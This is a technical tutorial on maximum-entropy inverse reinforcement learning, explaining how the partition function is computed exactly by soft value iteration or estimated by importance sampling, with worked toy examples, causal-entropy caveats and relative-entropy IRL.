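# Importance-Sampled Partition Functions in Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning

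## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its partition function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from the behaviour they produced. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number that scores what an agent does, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Often it is easier to demonstrate the behaviour than to specify the reward. A taxi driver can cross a city well without being able to say how many seconds of delay would justify avoiding a left turn. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even fitting a peg into a hole, judged from camera images, needs a non-trivial reward function. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the problem to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in 1964 as inverse optimal control, a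 name that roboticists still use.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state s (such as a road segment or the joint angles of a robot arm) and picks an action a (such as a turn or a set of motor torques). The agent receives a reward r(s, a), and the dynamics of the environment determine the next state, either with certainty or at random. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy for a fixed number of steps T, the horizon, produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), whose reward R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along it. Robotics papers often use a cost c(τ) = −R(τ) instead. In the inverse problem, the learner has the states, the actions and a set of demonstrations, which are trajectories of an expert doing the task, but not the reward.

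### From feature averages to a distribution over trajectories

Many rewards fit any given set of demonstrations. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a way to imitate an expert without identifying the true reward. They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features, R(τ) = θ·f(τ), where f(τ) holds the feature totals along the trajectory (such as miles of motorway or number of left turns) and θ holds the weights. A learner whose average feature totals match the expert's earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. But many distributions over trajectories have the same feature averages, and their method gave no reason to prefer one over another.

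Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the reason. Among all the distributions that match the expert's feature averages, they chose the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that favours particular trajectories no more than the averages require. Its form follows from a short calculation. The task is to maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) subject to two constraints: Σ p(τ) f(τ) must equal the average f̃ over the demonstrations, and the probabilities must sum to one. Attach a multiplier θ to the first constraint and λ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero:

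−log p(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0

So log p(τ) equals θ·f(τ) plus a constant, and the constant has to be whatever makes the probabilities sum to one:

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′

The multipliers of the matching constraint are the weights of the reward. Z is the partition function, a term from statistical physics, and its sum becomes an integral in continuous problems. Two trajectories with equal reward have equal probability, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The expert can therefore make mistakes, but their probability falls exponentially with the reward they lose. This form of the model assumes deterministic dynamics; if transitions are random, the probability of a trajectory also includes a factor for the transition probabilities.

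A problem with four possible trajectories is small enough to work out by hand. Give them rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0.

| Trajectory | R(τ) | exp(R(τ)) | p(τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 |
| τ₂ | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| τ₃ | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| τ₄ | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Sum | | Z ≈ 24.80 | 1.00 |

One of the four trajectories contributes 81 per cent of Z. Real problems are similarly lopsided on a much larger scale, because the exponential magnifies every difference in reward.

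The partition function Z sums over whole trajectories. An alternative in use at the time gives each action a probability according to the best total reward available after it, and normalises separately in every state. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin on the same road. The action-by-action model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, only because of where the roads fork. With a single Z for all three, each route gets a third. Ziebart and colleagues also tested both models on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The maximum-entropy model's predicted route covered at least 90 per cent of the distance actually driven on 53.0 per cent of test trips, against 50.4 per cent for the action-by-action model, and it gave the drivers' routes a higher average log probability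 (−6.85 against −7.91). The gain in route prediction is modest, and the cleanly defined likelihood matters more for what follows, though its normaliser involves every trajectory the agent could have taken.

### The likelihood and its gradient

The learner picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. With N demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N, the average log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = (1/N) Σ R(τᵢ) − log Z

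The first term is the average reward of the demonstrations, which is easy to compute. On its own it would be useless, because the learner could raise it indefinitely by adding a constant to every reward. The second term, which subtracts log Z, prevents this. In the toy problem, adding 5 to all four rewards raises both the first term and log Z by 5, so the likelihood doesn't change. The learner improves the fit by raising the reward of the demonstrated trajectories relative to the alternatives, which appear in the likelihood only through Z.

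To improve the reward by gradient ascent, the learner needs the derivative of log Z. By the chain rule it is (1/Z) Σ exp(R(τ)) ∇R(τ), where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the reward's parameters. But exp(R(τ))/Z is just p(τ), so this is an average of ∇R under the model itself. The whole gradient is then

∇ℓ = (average of ∇R over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇R over trajectories drawn from p)

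For a linear reward, ∇R(τ) is the feature vector f(τ), and the gradient is the difference between the expert's feature averages and the model's. It is zero when the two are equal, which is the matching constraint the derivation began with. Every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also global for linear rewards, so gradient ascent finds the best weights. Neural-network rewards use the same gradient formula, with ∇R computed by backpropagation. Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum-entropy justification no longer applies to them, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

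In the toy problem, suppose each of the four trajectories has its own adjustable reward, and an expert gives ten demonstrations: τ₁ seven times, τ₂ twice, τ₃ once and τ₄ never. The gradient for each reward is the trajectory's observed share minus the model's probability for it. For τ₁ this is 0.70 − 0.81 = −0.11, so its reward should fall even though the expert chose it most often, because the model already gives it too much probability. The rewards of τ₂ and τ₃ should rise by 0.09 and 0.06 per unit of step size, and that of τ₄ should fall by 0.04. The expert never demonstrated τ₄, so its reward changes only because the model gives it some probability. An algorithm that omits τ₄ when it computes Z therefore has no signal that τ₄ is a poor choice.

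Training therefore requires averages under p, which has Z as its denominator, and these must be recomputed whenever the reward changes. It does not strictly require the value of Z itself.

### Soft value iteration

Listing every trajectory is infeasible for all but very small problems. With four actions and fifty steps, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, action sequences. Most of them share continuations with others, since two trajectories that reach the same state at the same time can continue in the same ways. Dynamic programming sums over each set of continuations once and reuses the result.

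Soft value iteration does this backwards from the end of the horizon. Let Vₜ(s) be the soft value of state s with steps t through T−1 still to take.

1. After the last step no reward remains, so set V at time T to zero in every state.
2. Move one step back. For each state s and action a, add the immediate reward to the soft value of the next state s′: Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Vₜ₊₁(s′).
3. Combine the actions with a log-sum-exp: Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp(Qₜ(s, a)).
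4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until t = 0.

Step 3 uses the log-sum-exp where ordinary value iteration, the standard planning method, uses a maximum. The log-sum-exp is never smaller than the maximum and is close to it when one action is far better than the rest. It also directly gives a policy that takes action a in state s with probability exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)).

The start-state value equals log Z because exponentials turn sums into products. One step before the end, exp(V(s)) is Σₐ exp(r(s, a)), the sum of exponentiated rewards over all one-step trajectories from s. Two steps before the end, it is Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) · exp(V(s′)), which expands to the sum of exponentiated total rewards over all two-step trajectories. Repeating this back to t = 0 shows that exp(V₀(s₀)) is the sum over all full trajectories from s₀, which is Z. Gleave and Toyer prove the identity by multiplying the policy's action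 probabilities along a trajectory, where the soft values of the intermediate states cancel and leave exp(R(τ) − V₀(s₀)). Both arguments need a fixed start state and deterministic dynamics. With random transitions, the recursion has to average V, a logarithm, over next states, which generally gives a different result from taking the logarithm of the average.

Suppose the four trajectories of the toy problem come from two successive choices. The first leads to state A or state B and earns no reward. The second earns 3 or 1 from A, and 0 either way from B. The backward pass gives V(A) = log(e³ + e¹) ≈ 3.13 and V(B) = log 2 ≈ 0.69, so V(start) = log(22.80 + 2) = log 24.80 ≈ 3.21, the log of the partition function. The policy goes to A with probability 22.80/24.80 ≈ 0.92 and takes the better action there with probability 0.88, so the trajectory with reward 3 has probability 0.81, as in the table.

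A second, forward pass computes the averages needed for the gradient. It starts with all the probability on the start state, moves it forward according to the policy, and records how much reaches each state at each time. Multiplying these visit frequencies by the features and summing gives the model's feature averages without sampling.

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) give the time for an exact computation of this kind as on the order of |S|²|A|T, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. One factor of |S| arises because an action might lead to any state. Under deterministic dynamics, each action from a given state leads to only one state, so the time falls to the order of |S||A|T. With a thousand states, four actions and fifty steps, that is 200,000 terms instead of 10³⁰ trajectories. They also recommend doing the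 sums in logarithms and subtracting the largest term before exponentiating, since exponentiating a long trajectory's total reward easily causes numerical overflow.

Their paper also finds that the original 2008 algorithm only approximates the averages in the gradient. For example, it computes a single set of action probabilities and applies it at every time step, whereas the exact policy for a finite horizon changes as the end approaches. In a test on taxi routes in Porto, the older algorithm's predicted routes matched the driven distance roughly ten times worse than those of the exact version, and worse than predicting the shortest route. This seems at odds with the good results in Pittsburgh, but the two teams prepared their data differently, and the Pittsburgh team did not sum over all paths. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much error an approximate gradient causes in general,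 though it does give a reason not to assume the error is small.

### Where exact computation stops

A single backward pass takes little compute in a small problem, but training needs one for every reward update, since each update changes every exp(R(τ)) and therefore Z. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes this as solving a reinforcement learning problem at every gradient step. Route planning multiplies the computation, because each destination defines a slightly different decision process with its own soft values.

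Road networks show how large a problem the exact method can handle. They suit it because they are discrete, the map determines where each turn leads, and each junction offers few choices. Ziebart and colleagues modelled Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 road segments as states. For speed, and to limit circular routes, they summed over a smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of using the full partition function. The Porto network of Snoswell and colleagues had 292,604 segments and 594,933 turns, with demonstrated routes of up to 400 segments, so one sweep handles roughly 240 million terms. Training a model with 14 reward weights took about eight hours on a 24-core workstation.

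The Google Maps team had to change the computation itself to handle 200 million states. Standard soft value iteration starts with information only at the destination and spreads it outwards by one road segment per step, so it needs at least as many steps as there are segments in the longest shortest route in the network. The team instead started from the reward of the best route from every segment, which a classical shortest-path search finds quickly. In the toy problem, that would mean starting at 3 when the answer is 3.21. The team also compressed the graph, split the world into regions with separate reward models, and ran the soft recursion for a limited number of steps before switching to a deterministic best-route planner. On a set of metropolitan areas small enough to compare the two methods, this hybrid predicted 50.3 per cent of driving routes exactly, compared with 50.1 per cent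 for the full soft recursion with the same type of reward model. Cutting the recursion short evidently did not reduce accuracy there, but this may not hold for a robot arm early in training, because drivers mostly choose among a few sensible routes.

Each extra step in the horizon adds one more sweep through the states, so long horizons can be handled with enough computing time and hardware. Continuous states are harder to handle because the recursion keeps one number per state, which means the space must first be divided into cells. A robot arm with seven joints needs fourteen numbers to describe its positions and velocities. Ten cells per number makes 10¹⁴ cells, and storing a single soft value for each would take about 800 terabytes. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, state that the computation generally grows exponentially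 with the dimension of the state space. Continuous actions add a further difficulty because the sum in step 3 becomes an integral that rarely has a closed form.

The method can't be used when the dynamics are unknown, because step 2 of the recursion needs the next state s′ for every state and action, including those the expert never tried. A road map contains that information, but nobody has it for a robot hand pushing an object of unknown weight and friction. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) regard computing Z as the main computational challenge of the maximum-entropy approach and consider the exact method practical only in small, discrete domains.

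Two approximations avoid both the full recursion and sampling. Levine and Koltun use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the total reward near each demonstration with a quadratic function of the actions. The integral for Z then becomes Gaussian and has a known solution, but the approximation ignores alternatives far from the demonstration. Other researchers approximate or directly learn the soft value function from a set of basis functions. This avoids repeated planning, but Levine and Koltun say that such basis functions are hard to construct and do not carry over between domains.

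Both methods still need a model of the dynamics. The Laplace approximation requires computing how a small change in one action alters every later state, and Finn and colleagues criticize methods that learn a value function for needing a model too. However, a robot can produce trajectories by moving, even if no one knows the equations that govern them, and each recorded trajectory is one term of the sum that defines Z.

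## Estimating the partition function from sampled trajectories

A robot can record only a tiny share of the possible trajectories, and how it moves determines which ones it records, so adding up the recorded terms would not give Z. Importance sampling corrects for both problems. It requires the value of q(τ) for each recorded trajectory τ, where q is the distribution from which the trajectories were sampled.

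### Z as an average

Multiply and divide every term of the sum by q(τ):

Z = Σ exp(R(τ)) = Σ q(τ) · [exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)]

The right-hand side is an expected value: the average of exp(R(τ))/q(τ) when τ comes from q. The learner can therefore draw M trajectories from q and take the mean:

Ẑ = (1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Each ratio wⱼ = exp(R(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ) is an importance weight, and the factor 1/q(τⱼ) is the density correction. If the sampler draws one trajectory twice as often as another, the correction is half as large for the first trajectory, which offsets the extra draws. In continuous problems, q is a density and the sum defining Z becomes an integral, but the formula for Ẑ stays the same.

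In the toy problem with rewards 3, 1, 0 and 0, a uniform sampler has q = 1/4 for every trajectory. The four possible weights are 80.34, 10.87, 4 and 4, and their mean is Z = 24.80.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly Z, even when M is one. Its logarithm, which the likelihood uses, is not. For the estimate of Z to be unbiased, q must be positive wherever the quantity being summed is not zero, a general condition stated in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (Owen, 2025). Since an exponential is never zero, q must be positive for every trajectory that the environment allows. If a sampler can never produce τ₁, the estimate in the toy problem converges to e + 1 + 1 ≈ 4.72 instead of 24.80 as the number of samples grows.

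The same estimator is still in use. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on guided cost learning, estimates Z in this way.

### The self-normalised gradient

Putting Ẑ in place of Z gives a likelihood that the learner can compute:

ℓ̂(θ) = (1/N) Σ R(τᵢ) − log [(1/M) Σ wⱼ]

The first sum runs over the N demonstrations and the second over the M samples. To differentiate the logarithm, note that q does not depend on the reward's parameters, so the derivative of wⱼ is wⱼ∇R(τⱼ). The factor 1/M cancels, which leaves

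∇ℓ̂ = (1/N) Σ ∇R(τᵢ) − Σ w̃ⱼ ∇R(τⱼ), where w̃ⱼ = wⱼ / Σ wₖ

The normalised weights w̃ⱼ are positive and sum to one. The gradient pushes each demonstration's reward up with strength 1/N and each sampled trajectory's reward down with strength w̃ⱼ, so the upward and downward pushes each total one. The push on a sampled trajectory is strong if its current reward is high or if the sampler rarely produces it. With a neural-network reward, the learner backpropagates the corresponding strength for each trajectory. Finn and colleagues write the same gradient in terms of costs, but Z in their gradient formula is the sum of the weights, which is M times the estimate of the partition function.

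Gleave and Toyer reach this gradient from the other direction. They start from the exact gradient, which needs an average of ∇R under the model p, and rewrite that average as a ratio of two averages under q:

(average of ∇R under p) = (average of w∇R under q) / (average of w under q)

The self-normalised estimate uses the same samples to estimate the numerator and the denominator. Any constant factor in the weights cancels, so the learner needs to know q only up to a constant factor. Adding 5 to every reward also leaves the estimate unchanged, as with the exact likelihood. However, the estimate is biased for a finite number of samples because it is a ratio of two random quantities. Owen notes that this bias typically becomes negligible as the number of samples grows.

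### Why no model of the dynamics is needed

The weights contain q(τ), the probability of a whole trajectory. For a policy π acting in an environment with random transitions, this is a product of two parts:

q(τ) = D(τ) · π(τ)

D(τ) is the product of the start state's probability and the probabilities of every transition along the trajectory. π(τ) is the product of the probabilities with which the policy chose its actions. The learner can compute π(τ) because it ran the policy, but it needs a model of the dynamics to compute D(τ).

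If the dynamics and the start state are deterministic, D(τ) equals one for every trajectory that can occur, and q(τ) is just π(τ). For random dynamics, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the unknown part drops out. The model they fit also includes the transition probabilities, so leaving aside the baseline policy that their method adds, it has the form

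p(τ) = D(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ D(τ) exp(R(τ))

The importance weight is now

w = D(τ) exp(R(τ)) / [D(τ) π(τ)] = exp(R(τ)) / π(τ)

Suppose a robot's policy pushes an object with probability 0.25, and the object then slides with some unknown probability, say 0.3. The slide probability is a factor in both the model and the sampler, so it cancels, and the importance weight is exp(R)/0.25. To estimate the gradient, the robot runs its policy, records the trajectory and the probability of each action it took, and scores the trajectory with the current reward.

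D(τ) cancels only if both copies are the same. Samples from a simulator with the wrong friction have different transition probabilities from the real robot, so their weights are wrong by an unknown factor. Computing the weights also requires the action probabilities of the policy that produced the samples, which a log of someone else's driving does not contain.

### What the cancellation assumes when the dynamics are random

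The model p(τ) ∝ D(τ) exp(R(τ)) gives extra weight to high-reward trajectories whether the reward came from a good choice or from luck, because it has one normaliser for whole trajectories, including chance events the agent does not control. For example, an agent might choose between a safe payment of 2 and a lottery ticket that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, with a reward equal to the payment.

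| Outcome | Chance after the choice, D | exp(R) | D · exp(R) | Probability in the trajectory-level model | Probability in the causal-entropy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe payment of 2 | 1 | 7.39 | 7.39 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Ticket wins 5 | 0.1 | 148.41 | 14.84 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Ticket wins nothing | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

In the trajectory-level model, the agent chooses the ticket 68 per cent of the time, although the ticket is worth only 0.5 on average. The ticket also wins 94 per cent of the time, which no policy could bring about. A one-in-ten chance lowers the log of a trajectory's score by only 2.3, while the prize raises it by 5. Gleave and Toyer describe this as an agent that can choose its outcomes at a "log cost". In their example, an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a long, certain path or try a shortcut that fails half the time and gives a reward of −100 when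 it does. If discounting reduces the value of the delayed goal enough, the trajectory-level model favours the shortcut, though the certain path always has the higher expected reward.

The last column of the table comes from maximum causal entropy, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010 to deal with random dynamics. Causal entropy adds up only the randomness in the agent's choice of actions, given what has already happened. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means an action can depend on the past but not on the future of the trajectory. In the lottery, the causal model scores each action by its expected reward (2 for the safe payment and 0.5 for the ticket) and gives the ticket a probability of e^0.5/(e^0.5 + e^2) ≈ 0.18. It uses the recursion that averages soft values over next states. The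 trajectory-level model instead takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which gives the ticket a score of log(14.84 + 0.90) ≈ 2.76. Under deterministic dynamics, each action leads to only one next state, so the two models are identical.

Including D(τ) does not restore the original maximum-entropy argument either. The entropy of a full distribution over trajectories is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising this sum draws policies towards states with highly random transitions, an effect that *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) attributes to a "bonus entropy". *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) adds that the solution may not factor into a policy and the true dynamics, in which case no agent could produce that distribution. Boularias and colleagues describe the form with D(τ) as an approximation to a more complex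 distribution derived from the maximum-entropy principle.

The mismatch also affects the inferred reward. Let the reward be θ times the payment, with a true θ of 1, and let the expert behave as the causal model predicts. The expert then earns 1.73 on average. At θ = 1, the average payment under the trajectory-level model is 3.85, because it includes so many wins. Maximum likelihood matches the two averages by lowering θ to about 0.24, roughly a quarter of its true value. A planner that maximises expected reward would still take the safe payment, since a smaller positive θ does not change which option is better. With several features, the distortion can be larger for those that depend more on chance, and the ranking of options can change.

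In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) assume deterministic dynamics but say in a footnote that the analysis stays largely the same for random dynamics, because the transition probabilities don't depend on the reward and factor out of likelihood ratios. This is correct for the importance weights, but it doesn't resolve the lottery problem, which arises because a single Z lets a high reward shift probability between chance outcomes. Gleave and Toyer are stricter and treat guided cost learning as well-founded only when the dynamics are deterministic.

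A method that works from recorded trajectories could not easily switch to the causal model. The causal recursion averages a logarithm over all possible next states of each action, and a single recorded trajectory contains only one of them. The difference between the two models is probably small for a robot arm that moves almost identically each time it receives the same commands. It matters more for a car among other drivers, where much of the outcome is outside the agent's control.

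### The ideal sampler

Any sampler that meets the support condition gives an unbiased estimate of Z, but the estimates scatter more widely for some samplers than for others. Owen's general variance formula becomes, in the notation used here and with deterministic dynamics,

Var(Ẑ) = (1/M) Σ (exp(R(τ)) − Z·q(τ))² / q(τ)

Each term is a measure of how far q(τ) is from being proportional to exp(R(τ)), divided by q(τ). Drawing a low-reward trajectory too often therefore does limited harm, while drawing a high-reward one too rarely can make its term very large. For the uniform sampler in the toy problem, a single weight has a standard deviation of about 32, which is larger than Z. Although the problem has only four trajectories, the learner would need about 670 draws to reduce the standard deviation of Ẑ to 5 per cent of Z.

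The importance-sampling estimate of Z has zero variance if the sampling distribution q is the model distribution p, so that q(τ) = exp(R(τ))/Z. Each weight then equals exp(R(τ)) · Z/exp(R(τ)) = Z, so one draw gives Z exactly.

Using the ideal sampler would be circular. The learner needs q(τ) to compute a weight, and q(τ) contains Z. It also needs the soft-optimal policy for the current reward to draw the trajectories, and computing that policy is the planning problem that sampling was meant to avoid. In the toy problem, the soft policy that goes to A with probability 0.92 gives every draw a weight of 24.80, but the backward pass that found this policy had already computed Z. Owen makes the same point about importance sampling in general and treats the ideal sampler as a guide for choosing a practical one.

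Markov chain Monte Carlo methods partly avoid the circularity. They change a sample at random and accept or reject the change according to the ratio of the exponentials, which lets them draw from p without knowing Z. But Finn, Christiano and colleagues point out that these methods can take arbitrarily long to produce a diverse set of samples when p has several separate peaks. On a physical robot, changing one action also alters all the later states, so the robot would have to carry out every proposed change to find the resulting reward.

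The gradient estimate would be noisy even with perfect sampling from p, because with equal weights the self-normalised estimate is an ordinary average of ∇R over M random trajectories. In the toy problem, four draws from p give Z exactly, but they estimate the probability of τ₁, which is 0.81, by its share of the draws, and that share has a standard deviation of about 0.20. Owen shows that the best sampler for a self-normalised average is proportional to p(τ) times the distance between the averaged quantity and its mean. For the probability of τ₁, this means drawing τ₁ half the time instead of 81 per cent of the time, which lowers the standard deviation by about a fifth in large samples but never to zero. Owen constructs a different estimator that can approach zero variance by using two samplers, one for values above the mean and one for values below it. However, the best pair depends on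 the quantity, and the gradient of a neural-network reward has a separate component for each parameter.

### What happens when the samples miss the best trajectory

Suppose the learner doesn't know which trajectories are good and draws four of the toy trajectories uniformly. The estimate depends almost entirely on how often τ₁ is drawn. Each draw misses τ₁ with probability 0.75, so all four miss it with probability 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32.

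| Times τ₁ appears in four draws | Probability | Estimate of Z (true value 24.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 4.0 to 10.9 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 23.1 to 28.2 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 42.2 to 45.6 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 61.3 to 80.3 |

The possible estimates average 24.80, as they must for an unbiased estimator. But a learner with one set of draws gets only one of these estimates, and nearly a third of the time it is less than half the true value. For example, the draws might contain τ₂ once and the zero-reward trajectories three times. The weights are then 10.87, 4, 4 and 4, and the estimate is 22.87/4 ≈ 5.7. The learner cannot tell from these weights that the estimate is too low, because they are fairly even, with the largest less than three times the smallest.

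The effect on the gradient is worse. Suppose the ten demonstrations are the same as before, and the three zero-reward draws are τ₃ twice and τ₄ once.

| Trajectory | Share of demonstrations | Estimated model probability | Sampled gradient | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ | 0.70 | 0 | +0.70 | −0.11 |
| τ₂ | 0.20 | 0.48 | −0.28 | +0.09 |
| τ₃ | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.25 | +0.06 |
| τ₄ | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.04 |

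Three of the four signs are wrong. The reward of τ₁ was already too high, and the update raises it further because the sample contains no copy of τ₁ to lower it. That makes τ₁ an even larger part of Z, so the next set of draws that misses it will underestimate Z by more. Fresh draws will eventually include τ₁ and correct the error. If the learner keeps reusing the same four draws, it can raise the reward of τ₁ indefinitely, and the sampled likelihood will keep improving.

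In the earlier example with 10³⁰ action sequences, a million uniform draws would have about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of including any particular sequence. Uniform sampling can still work if a great many trajectories are about equally good or the reward is nearly flat, but neither holds when only skilled behaviour earns a high reward. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) identifies generating a representative set of non-optimal trajectories as a key challenge for such methods. The ideal set also changes with every reward update, so Finn and colleagues retrain the sampler during learning. The earlier methods they compare against used a q fixed in advance, either uniform or close to the demonstrations.

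## Relative-entropy IRL: weighting samples from a fixed baseline policy

Boularias and colleagues designed relative-entropy IRL for tasks without an accurate model of the dynamics. It keeps a linear reward, R(τ) = θ·f(τ), and estimates the gradient from trajectories sampled by a policy that stays fixed during training. It selects the trajectory distribution closest to that of a chosen baseline policy among those that fit the demonstrations, whereas maximum-entropy IRL selects the most random one.

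### Staying close to a baseline

Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far a distribution P departs from a reference distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(τ) ln [P(τ) / Q(τ)]

The relative entropy is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as P moves probability to trajectories that are rare under Q. It is infinite if P gives positive probability to a trajectory that is impossible under Q, so the baseline policy must give some probability to every trajectory the expert might produce. Q is the distribution over trajectories that the baseline policy produces in the real environment. If U(τ) is the product of the baseline's action probabilities along a trajectory, then Q(τ) = D(τ)U(τ), where D(τ) is again the product of the start-state and transition probabilities.

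The learner picks the P with the smallest divergence from Q, subject to a constraint on each feature i:

|Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̃ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ

As before, f̃ᵢ is the average of the feature over the demonstrations. The threshold εᵢ allows for the fact that a few demonstrations give only a rough estimate of the expert's true average. To set it, Boularias and colleagues propose Hoeffding's bound, which limits how far the mean of n bounded samples is likely to stray from the true mean:

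εᵢ = √(−ln(1 − δ) / 2n) · (1 + γ + … + γᵀ) · (max fᵢ − min fᵢ)

Here n is the number of trajectories, δ is a confidence level such as 0.95, and γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. The formula's last two factors give the widest possible range of the feature's total. The 2011 paper also describes δ as a bound on the probability of a large error, but that can't be right for this formula, because a larger δ gives a wider threshold.

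### From the constraints to a reward

The derivation runs parallel to the one for maximum entropy. Each feature constraint has a multiplier θᵢ. It is positive if the model's average ends up at the lower edge of the permitted range, negative if it ends up at the upper edge, and zero if it lies in between. With η as the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one, setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

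ln [P(τ) / Q(τ)] + 1 − θ·f(τ) + η = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(τ′) exp(θ·f(τ′))

The multipliers are again the reward weights. Z is now the average of exp(R(τ)) over trajectories from the baseline policy. For the toy problem with a uniform baseline, that average is 24.80/4 = 6.20.

Substituting this solution back into the problem gives the dual function, which depends only on θ:

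g(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z − Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|

The first two terms are the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, up to a constant that does not depend on the reward. The last term comes from the thresholds and penalises large weights. It is the same penalty that the lasso, a standard regression method, uses to set unhelpful weights to zero. The dual is concave, like the maximum-entropy likelihood, but it has a kink wherever a weight is zero. The learner therefore follows a subgradient, which replaces the missing derivative at the kink with a fixed choice of slope:

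∂g/∂θᵢ = f̃ᵢ − Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − αᵢεᵢ, with αᵢ = 1 if θᵢ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise

A one-feature version of the toy problem shows how much the thresholds can reduce a weight. Let the feature equal 1 if a trajectory goes to state A and 0 if it goes to B. Nine of the ten demonstrations go to A, so f̃ = 0.9, while a uniform baseline goes there half the time. With no threshold, the model must match the demonstrated odds of nine to one, which requires a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. With ten demonstrations and 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's formula gives a threshold of 0.39. The model then has to give A a probability of only 51 per cent, and the weight falls to 0.05. With a thousand demonstrations in the same proportions, the threshold would be 0.04 and the weight 1.83.

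Boularias and colleagues point out that the method does not require an optimal expert. They also state that the expected return of the policy extracted from P differs from the expert's by at most Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|. The feature constraints guarantee this bound between P and the demonstrations when returns are computed with the learned weights. If the dynamics are random, however, P can give lucky outcomes more probability than any policy could, as in the lottery example, so the bound may not hold for the extracted policy.

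### The baseline and the sampler

To estimate the subgradient, the learner samples trajectories with some policy π. The transition probabilities cancel from the importance weight as before, but the baseline adds a factor U(τ):

w(τ) = [U(τ) / π(τ)] · exp(θ·f(τ))

The whole algorithm needs only action probabilities and feature totals:

1. Average each feature over the demonstrations and set the thresholds.
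2. Run π to collect a set of trajectories. For each one, record the feature totals and the ratio U(τ)/π(τ).
3. Compute the weights for the current θ and divide each by their sum.
4. Use the normalised weights to average the features over the samples, and put this average into the subgradient in place of the exact one.
5. Move θ a small step along the subgradient and return to step 3.

Since π does not depend on θ, the learner can collect the trajectories once and reuse them for every update. A method that solves a new reinforcement learning problem at each update needs fresh trajectories each time.

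The baseline U and the sampler π are easy to confuse because both are policies and both appear in the weight. U is part of the model, so changing it changes the distribution the learner is fitting, whereas π affects only how the learner estimates that distribution. In the toy problem with rewards 3, 1, 0 and 0, let the "mostly B" policy go to B 90 per cent of the time and then pick each of the two actions with equal probability.

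| Baseline U | Sampler π | Weights of τ₁, τ₂, τ₃, τ₄ | Expected estimate of Z | P(τ₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 20.09, 2.72, 1, 1 | 6.20 | 0.81 |
| Uniform | Mostly B | 100.43, 13.59, 0.56, 0.56 | 6.20 | 0.81 |
| Mostly B | Uniform | 4.02, 0.54, 1.80, 1.80 | 2.04 | 0.49 |
| Mostly B | Mostly B | 20.09, 2.72, 1, 1 | 2.04 | 0.49 |

With a uniform baseline, switching to the mostly-B sampler leaves Z and P unchanged but makes the weights far more uneven, so the estimate will vary more. If the baseline and sampling policies are the same, U/π is one and the weight is just exp(R(τ)). The top and bottom rows therefore have identical weights. Their models still differ because the uniform sampler draws τ₁ five times as often as the mostly-B sampler does.

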